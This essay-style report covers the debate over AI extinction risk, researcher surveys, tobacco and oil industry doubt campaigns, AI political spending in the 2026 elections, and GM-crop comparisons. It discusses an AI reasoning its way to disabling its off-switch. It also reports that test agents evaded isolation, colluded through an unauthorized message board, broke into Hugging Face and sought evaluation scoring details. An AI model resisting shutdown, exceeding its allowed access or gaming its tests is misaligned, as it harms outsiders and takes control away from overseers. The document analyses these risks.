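Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They said that evolution gave social animals that wish, but AI systems have not evolved. The psychologist Steven Pinker had similarly written that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence."

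The usual reply is that a machine could resist control without any wish for power, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody interferes. Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and has a 10 percent chance of being switched off on the way. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected score of 0.9, while disabling it gives 1. A robot that maximizes its expected score will therefore disable the switch, unless doing so takes more than 0.1 off its score.

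In a Facebook debate with Russell and others, LeCun answered that designers would have to be very foolish to leave out such costs. Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley proposed instead to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the machine's owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If the machine acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it lets the owner switch it off whenever the action would be harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, as long as the owner can recognize a harmful action.

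LeCun and Pinker were right that intelligence alone will not make a machine want to dominate, but there was always a better argument for concern. LeCun and Russell actually disagreed about whether engineers would reliably think of every safeguard, and the record of ordinary software gives reason to doubt that they would.

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objected that every doomsday scenario requires a long chain of events, any of which might not happen. This is a good reason to doubt a detailed scenario, but it does not make the total risk negligible. If six events must all occur and each has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is 0.6⁶, or almost 5 percent. Other chains of events may add to that risk.

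### Distraction from present harms

Other researchers object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that vague ideas about extinction serve as a "smokescreen".

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody has to choose between the two concerns. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about readers, but weaker evidence about laboratories and government agencies, where money and staff spent on one problem are not available for another.

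### What changed in 2023

By early 2023 chatbots could pass professional examinations and write working programs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind them, left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and LeCun, published essays that spring on how AI systems might escape control.

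The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published at the end of May 2023, says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It gives no probability and proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign. The signatures show only that many leading researchers took the danger seriously.

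LeCun did not sign, and he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto that June. Ng also remained unconvinced. However, the argument among the doubters has shifted. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* reports that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI will not soon be able to do. When asked, some academics say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet they seem to live as before.

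### What the surveys found

Public statements come from people who choose to speak, so Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" and how good or bad its effects would be. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Year by which the machines have a 50 percent chance of existing |
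|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |

The forecast date for the machines moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent. Most respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

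A further question in 2023 asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Answers varied widely. The median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

Only 15 percent of the researchers invited to the survey responded, and worried researchers might have been more willing to take part. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, the true median would be zero. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 95 percent of the people who began the survey finished it, so few left when they reached the questions on extinction. Only about 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most usefully,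 respondents who had given the subject little or no thought produced the same 5 percent median. None of this measures what the other 85 percent think, but it makes it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result.

Wording is a bigger problem. One version of the extinction question asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI, and its median answer was 10 percent. The median for all AI disasters was 5 percent, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap shows that mentioning a cause can double the answer. Wording also affected answers about timing. In 2023 the researchers gave 2047 as the date for machines that can do every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every occupation.

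*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of such framing effects, and also that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Survey results depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of a Harvard audience to a version of the extinction question, asked before a talk on the subject. The median was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure, partly because the audience had chosen to attend.

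RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The survey had about 50 percent more respondents than Grace's, but a response rate of 4 percent. Its result is compatible with Grace's, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But a researcher who ranks the two this way may not mean the 5 percent very seriously, which is a fair reason to treat it as rough.

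Support for safety research has grown more clearly. In 2016, 47 percent of surveyed researchers wanted society to give it higher priority, compared with 68 percent in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). That study defined safety broadly, as making systems robust and trustworthy, so a researcher could agree without fearing a catastrophe. A forum post, *2022 AI expert survey results*, argued that if AI researchers believe safety research is important, it probably is. Etzioni had appealed to experts to support the opposite side, and the argument is no stronger here. Van Erven, who regretted taking part in one of Grace's surveys, complained that the questions never specified how extinction would happen.

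Grace accepts that the survey answers are not reliable forecasts. She rightly values them because people used to say that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the answers disprove it.

In September 2026 AI Impacts published the results of its fourth survey, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The 1,580 researchers had answered in 2024, before AI agents could do a day's skilled work on their own, so the results are a record of earlier opinion. Two newer surveys asked different questions:

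- **Catastrophe within five years.** In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged late in 2025 that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so the result cannot stand beside Grace's figures for extinction.
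- **Slowing down.** More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until 2026, researchers who dismissed the risk of losing control of AI could say that nobody had seen it happen outside small experiments. That July, OpenAI was testing how well a large number of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. The agents broke into Hugging Face, an independent company that runs a website for sharing AI models. In an investigation published in August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them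 took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The incident is direct evidence against the argument that machines won't cross a boundary without a built-in drive. As far as anyone knows, no one had given the agents a wish for power or told them to attack Hugging Face. Information about the scoring was useful for the task, and breaking in was a way to get it, much as disabling its off switch helps Russell's robot deliver coffee. The incident also shows part of the mechanism that van Erven found missing from the surveys.

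There are limits to what the attack proves. OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking, so the agents had both the skill and a reason to look for weaknesses, and an office assistant might behave differently. People also discovered and investigated the attack. Nobody died, and the agents did not gain lasting control of anything. A skeptic can reasonably call the incident a serious failure of computer security.

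People have now observed AI agents evading isolation, coordinating with each other and harming an outsider while pursuing a goal set by their test, so some of the risk is no longer speculative. By contrast, the accidents that biologists feared from recombinant DNA never occurred. The step from the observed AI behavior to an irreversible loss of control is still speculative.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, predicted in 2019 that AI systems would have smaller failures before any that could cause extinction, and that people would learn from the smaller ones. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy thought it rash to count on this. The first part of Shah's prediction has been right so far, but whether people learn from the smaller failures depends on what companies and governments do.

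### Alarm and dissent in late 2026

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his warning that the industry had not internalized the "civilizational stakes" of rushing toward superintelligence. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes growing alarm inside the companies. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, whose work on human preferences had helped make chatbots useful, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

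Others gave numbers. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent and called this "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, wrote that there was about a 50 percent chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

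Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. The figures support her. Spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, while 70 percent over three years is about 33 percent a year. Williams attached a condition that Hubinger did not, but this can hardly explain a thirtyfold difference between people who know the same technology. Researchers use the numbers to say how worried they are. It would still be a mistake to dismiss the worry because the numbers are poor, since nobody has better data for a low figure.

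The most developed dissent from the warnings no longer depends on AI being weak or far away. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutions to reform,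 and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense.

Their argument about pace is convincing for jobs and economic growth, because a hospital or a court cannot reorganize itself in a month. It is less reassuring about accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so the accident did not depend on any organization adopting them. Breaking into a computer also has a checkable result, and AI is improving fastest at tasks of that kind. Their advice on resilience still applies to such accidents, since stronger computer security would help whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

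## Companies and warnings about their products, from tobacco in 1953 to AI in 2026

Academics such as Narayanan and Kapoor dispute warnings, and so do companies. Some companies have paid to spread doubts that their own scientists did not share. American cigarette makers developed this tactic in the 1950s, and other industries copied it.

### The tobacco strategy

In December 1953 Ernst Wynder and two colleagues reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice had given 44 percent of them cancer. Studies of patients had already linked smoking to lung cancer. That month the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and sought help from John Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Much of what historians know about the next forty years comes from the companies' files, which lawsuits and leaks made public in the 1990s. Allan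 Brandt's *The Cigarette Century* (2007) and Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) both draw on them.

Hill advised the companies to pay for research instead of just denying the charge. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said they believed their products were not harmful to health, and they promised to fund studies through a new committee. Its scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, thought that cancer was largely hereditary. The committee spent much of its money on the general biology of cancer rather than on what smoke does to the lungs. The companies could therefore point to real work by respected scientists that was unlikely to show that cigarettes cause disease.

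The tobacco companies also stressed whatever remained unproven about the harm from smoking. In a 1969 memo, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. Smokers and lawmakers were less likely to act while the question seemed open, so the companies did not have to prove that cigarettes were safe.

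Dissenting experts helped keep open the question of whether smoking causes cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher, a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and more likely to get cancer. The idea was reasonable, but smokers got lung cancer at about nine times the rate of nonsmokers, and in 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that a gene explaining the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 12 percent of nonsmokers carried it, 108 percent of smokers would have to, which is impossible. The gene would therefore have to be rare among nonsmokers and far more common among smokers, and nobody had found one like that. Fisher seems to have believed what he said, but that did not make his doubts any less useful to the companies.

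All this delayed regulation. In 1965, a year after the US surgeon general concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs and stopped states from requiring stronger ones. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobbying group, described the industry's approach in 1972 as a "holding strategy" that involved "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it." The Food and Drug Administration did not gain authority over cigarettes until 2009, 55 years after the Frank Statement.

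The tobacco companies' offense was to say in public what their own experts did not believe. Doubting a risk is not misconduct in itself, and calling for more research is often good advice. But in 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories, including those of tobacco companies, and reported that all but one of the people they met thought smoking caused lung cancer. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had defrauded the public for decades. Guest's comparison of AI companies with tobacco companies would need similar evidence that AI companies' public statements contradict what their own experts believe.

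### Oil companies and DuPont

Scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, began modeling the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate around 1980. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues compared the company's projections with later temperatures and found that between 63 and 83 percent had been accurate. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that about 80 percent of the internal documents they analyzed acknowledged human-caused warming, while 81 percent of the company's paid newspaper articles expressed doubt about it. ExxonMobil accuses them of choosing documents selectively, but the gap is too wide for selective choice to explain convincingly. Employing good scientists does not guarantee that a company's publicity will be honest, and this applies to AI companies with large safety teams too.

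DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, eventually changed sides. When two chemists argued in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, DuPont asked for more evidence and promised to stop production if credible data showed a threat to health. It then helped lead an industry campaign against regulation. In 1986, a year after British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, DuPont supported international limits. But in early March 1988 its chief executive told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining over much of the world, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

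New evidence was one reason for this change, and money was probably another. DuPont was well placed to sell substitutes, and international limits would also bind its foreign rivals. The limits were still right, since the ozone layer has begun to recover. Showing that a company would profit from a rule is not enough to discredit the rule, because the public may need it too.

### Baum's forecast

In 2018 Seth Baum, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, considered whether doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would become politicized as doubt about tobacco's harms had. He defined politicized skepticism as doubt voiced publicly for some purpose other than understanding the question better. He saw two likely motives for it in AI. Companies might want to protect their profits from regulation, and academics might want to protect their field's reputation and funding,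 which had suffered when earlier promises failed.

Baum found little of it at the time. Nobody was running advertising campaigns against the idea of superintelligence, and skeptics rarely attacked the people they disagreed with. An earlier survey had found 45 projects trying to build AI with general intelligence, and only two dismissed the risks. He saw some hints of it, including skeptical remarks by Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, but he had no proof of what motivated the remarks.

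He expected more if advanced AI became profitable and regulation threatened the profits. He also thought the tactic could work unusually well in AI, because many of the people who know most about AI make their living by building it, whereas outside doctors studied the harm from cigarettes. Doubt about superintelligence would also be hard to dispel, because a test that went wrong might cause the catastrophe.

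Both of Baum's conditions now hold. AI companies have large revenues to protect, and in December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. People in the industry did start spending heavily on politics, but mostly to back candidates and argue about who should write the rules, rather than to spread doubt about the science. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, bought an ad in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". A group that can help elect friendly lawmakers has less need to persuade anyone that superintelligence is impossible.

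The other motive Baum described, AI researchers' need to defend their field, seems to have faded. He had suggested that they would feel it less during a boom, and the boom has continued. He also noted that technology companies and their employees often support different political causes, which was clear in the 2026 elections.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The largest political operation in AI is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it began in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties. The network's main aim is a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's spending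 tracker. Cigarette makers gained something similar in 1965, when Congress blocked stronger state warnings. A single national rule can be sensible for a product sold everywhere, depending on how strict it is.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, covers the network's lead committee from August to December 2025. The committee took in $50.3 million, all but about $300,000 of it from four people who gave $12.5 million each. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave through their venture capital firm, which invests in AI. The other two donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

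A rival network, Public First, formed in response and calls for stronger safeguards. Its parent, the nonprofit Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. The AI company Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that the money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, several Anthropic employees have given directly to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

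| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | One federal framework that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger regulation and safety safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the parent nonprofit; Anthropic staff, $3.2 million to the super PACs |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | $23.3 million by 22 October |
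| Most expensive race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| Affiliate with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from donors on both sides and compares them with the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries. The comparison is fair as a complaint about the influence of wealth, but misleading if it suggests that the industry has one position, since the two sides spent much of the money campaigning against each other.

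Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, became the main target because he had sponsored the RAISE Act. In June 2026 he ran in a Democratic primary for a safe seat in Congress. Public First and smaller groups that favored regulation supported him, and AI-focused committees together spent nearly $19 million on his behalf, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. Including the money spent against him, the total was about $27 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million because it counts only the two large networks.

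Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher. His loss kept Leading the Future's chief opponent out of Congress, but it is hard to attribute the result to the group's money, because Bores's supporters outspent it by more than two to one. Lasher also had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2026). The industry did not gain an ally either, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

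The race also set OpenAI's staff against its president. By early June, OpenAI employees had given Bores $57,500 while Brockman's money was paying for ads against him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Brockman had promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, but he dropped the second half that autumn. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the reversal to pressure from employees. No tobacco company faced comparable opposition from its employees in the 1950s, which is a reason to expect AI companies to have more trouble maintaining a false public position.

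By October, Leading the Future was reporting no new donations for the previous quarter, while groups that favored regulation were growing. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) lists new money for several of these groups, including $4 million in spending announced by Tomorrow Together.

Leading the Future then lost its most expensive general election race. It spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her opponent "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman, who lost his seat. Public First had also spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November.

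These results are weak evidence about what voters think of AI regulation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. White's widely quoted total of $74.7 million spent on losing campaigns is no better evidence, because more than $64 million of it was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio race.

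Leading the Future's victories are equally weak evidence that its spending worked. At one point 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting, according to an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If each had a 90 percent chance without any help, about 23 of the 26 would have won anyway. In the general election, close races received only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending, by Sledge's count. The safest conclusion is that the money achieved little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

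### Companies that warn about their own product

The main difference between AI and the disputes over tobacco and GM food is that AI company leaders have warned about their own products. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Monsanto never suggested that its soybeans posed such a risk, and cigarette makers did not tell customers that smoking might kill them until the law required it. As a result, critics of AI companies have looked for a hidden motive behind the warnings rather than the reassurances.

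In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes three suspicions about AI companies' warnings. One is that the warnings are marketing, because an AI that could kill everyone must also be capable of running an office. Another is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry gets rules that serve its own interests. On this view, leading companies want the public to think AI is too dangerous to trust to any but a few large firms. Andrew Ng made this charge in 2023, saying that some large companies would rather not compete with free, open models. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Sacks came from venture capital, an industry that usually prefers lighter regulation.

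Alexander calls all three theories clearly false. He first argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, citing Grace's latest survey, in which most respondents were academics, and the warnings of Hinton and Bengio. He also points to people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he stood to lose about $2 million in shares.

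This argument is persuasive against the idea that companies invented the danger. Alexander overstates it when he says Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton worked at Google for a decade before he resigned. He also says company employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, but he cites no survey comparing the two groups. Still, his examples show that worry is common outside the companies, which is enough to refute the claim that it is only a sales pitch.

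Alexander also argues that the founders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence at length in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he cofounded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

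The tobacco companies' files showed that they were alarmed in private while reassuring the public. The founders of AI companies have made older statements about the danger that match their newer ones, which is good evidence that they are sincere. It does not show that their companies use the warnings without self-interest, because someone can hold a belief for ten years and then discover that it helps to recruit staff, attract investors and persuade governments. Anthropic in particular has built its reputation on taking the risks seriously, so it benefits when others think the risks are large.

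His remaining argument is that these plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that says its product may kill its customers invites lawsuits, regulation and public hatred. That makes a deliberate scheme less likely, but businesses do adopt foolish plans. Leading the Future, for example, spent $37.6 million on candidates and angered its own donors' employees.

The marketing theory is more plausible in a weaker form, in which companies believe in the danger and also enjoy the attention. Anthropic says it gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected cyber defenders because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. Holding back a product reduces sales, but the announcement advertises what the product can do. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how much each motive mattered, but software makers can check whether the flaws are real.

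As for distraction, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that a company hoping to draw readers' attention away from immediate harms would be disappointed.

### Do the companies want rules that shut out rivals?

OpenAI's president spent $25 million on a campaign against strict state laws, while Anthropic paid to promote stronger ones. This split counts against the capture theory, under which leading firms should be lobbying together for strict rules to keep out competitors. Andreessen and Horowitz's opposition fits the theory better, since they invest in young companies that heavy rules might burden.

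A 2025 California law, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Small startups are exempt from those duties, so the law is a poor tool for keeping them out of the market. Anthropic now wants governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and, ultimately, block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic makes some of the most capable models, so it would be among the first companies affected.

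Some of Anthropic's other requests serve its commercial interests much more directly. It wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and action against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Both measures would hinder Chinese competitors, whose models are often cheaper. Anthropic defends them on national security grounds. That argument could be correct, as DuPont's argument for a ban on CFCs was, but Anthropic's own assurance is almost no evidence for it. Lawmakers should ask for evidence on these proposals from people who do not sell AI.

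OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its warnings. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that a new agency license the most powerful AI systems. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, and argued that the federal government should handle such risks. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a powerful model would be "disastrous".

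A company can fear a catastrophe and still think a particular bill is badly written. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But companies tend to raise objections when a binding law is about to pass, while supporting regulation in general requires nothing of them. Altman's reversal on licensing counts against the capture theory, since a company with a long-term plan to shut out rivals would be unlikely to abandon its best means of doing so. The reversal also shows that his 2023 warning committed OpenAI to very little.

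Part of the inconsistency comes from treating a company as one person. Alexander quotes Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley presented a plan for AI laboratories to avoid a dangerous race by cooperating. He recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers correctly, the people who feared a race and the people who wanted to win it worked for the same company, and both groups were probably sincere.

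### The interests of people who warn

People who warn about AI also have careers and money at stake. A researcher at a safety organization may lose their job if donors decide the danger is small, and an author who predicts extinction sells more books if readers find the prediction plausible. These interests are usually worth less than a founder's shares, but they lead people to notice some evidence and overlook the rest, as Pollack recognized in the dispute over recombinant DNA.

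The two groups also overlap. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype cofounder who has funded research on AI risk for years, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Alexander worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that includes an ending in which AI kills everyone, so he is not a neutral judge of Kokotajlo's warnings. Counting experts who know each other, share donors and read the same essays overstates the number of independent opinions.

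Resigning from a well-paid job is better evidence of sincerity, because the person gives up income, but it does not show that the person is right. Fisher was sincere, and he was wrong about smoking. Yann LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. His stake is a reason to check his arguments, but he was making similar ones long before he had that company. A reader who accepts this defense for Amodei has to accept it for LeCun.

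Money supporting AI regulation deserves more scrutiny than it has received. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic. The sources of most of the other $60 million are not public. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with secret donors, but the donors of nearly all the money given to its super PACs are public.

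Anthropic bans the use of its donations in elections, but they can still free up other money for campaigns if Public First Action spends them on public education. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculates that at least $5.5 million raised by the nonprofit came from other donors. Some of them may be Anthropic employees or investors whose shares would rise in value if the rules favored the company, or they may have nothing to gain. Voters cannot tell which until the group publishes the donors' names.

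## Whether AI is following the path of GM crops, 2019 to 2026

Before AI became an election issue, two writers had compared it with GM crops. One was Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, in *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*. He recalled that people had expected genetic modification to extend life, transform production and reduce poverty, while science fiction had long used it in stories about scientists' hubris. AI has also prompted grand promises and frightening stories, but so did nanotechnology, and no government stopped it. To predict what will happen to AI, one has to know how unease about GM food led to a halt in approvals.

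In 2023, Charlie Harrison examined whether protesters could bring about an American pause in AI development within about five years, as European campaigners had helped to stop approvals of GM crops. He spent 70 to 80 hours reading about the GM dispute and surveyed six historians of it, then spent ten more hours on research about social movements. He disclosed that he had joined several AI protests.

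Harrison thought the protesters had some advantages. The public was worried, small protests attracted reporters, and AI companies were probably spending no more on lobbying than biotechnology companies had. He thought the protesters' main handicap was that no party in power wanted a pause, and he could not tell whether a trigger event would change this. He concluded that a pause was possible but would be hard to win.

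One weakness of his method is that he studied a campaign that won, and the things that seem to explain its success may have been just as common in campaigns that lost. But his claims about AI were specific enough to check against what happened next.

The claim about lobbying went out of date first, as Harrison had warned it might. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Donors on both sides of the dispute over AI regulation put more than $180 million into the 2026 elections. Lobbying and election spending differ, but political spending on AI is no longer small by comparison. AI companies were also running advertisements to win back the public, according to *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly* (Wilkins, 2026).

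Harrison was right that small protests get attention. When Sam Altman spoke in London in May 2023, outlets including the BBC and Time covered a protest there. But the opposition that changed laws three years later came mostly from people who did not want a data center near their homes.

### How worried the public is

In YouGov polls from 2023 that Harrison cites, 46 or 47 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons. Fewer than one in 200 named AI as the most important political issue.

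By September 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults held this view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. In another September poll, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow the technology down rather than stop it.

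The pollsters asked different questions in 2023 and 2026, so their results cannot show how much the worry grew, only that it is common in both parties. Neither party has gained much from the worry, since 39 percent of the adults in Labow's poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

The geography of concern about AI is almost the reverse of that in the GM dispute. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a survey of nine countries in which 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35 percent of people in continental Europe. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Europeans resisted GM food because they fear new technology in general.

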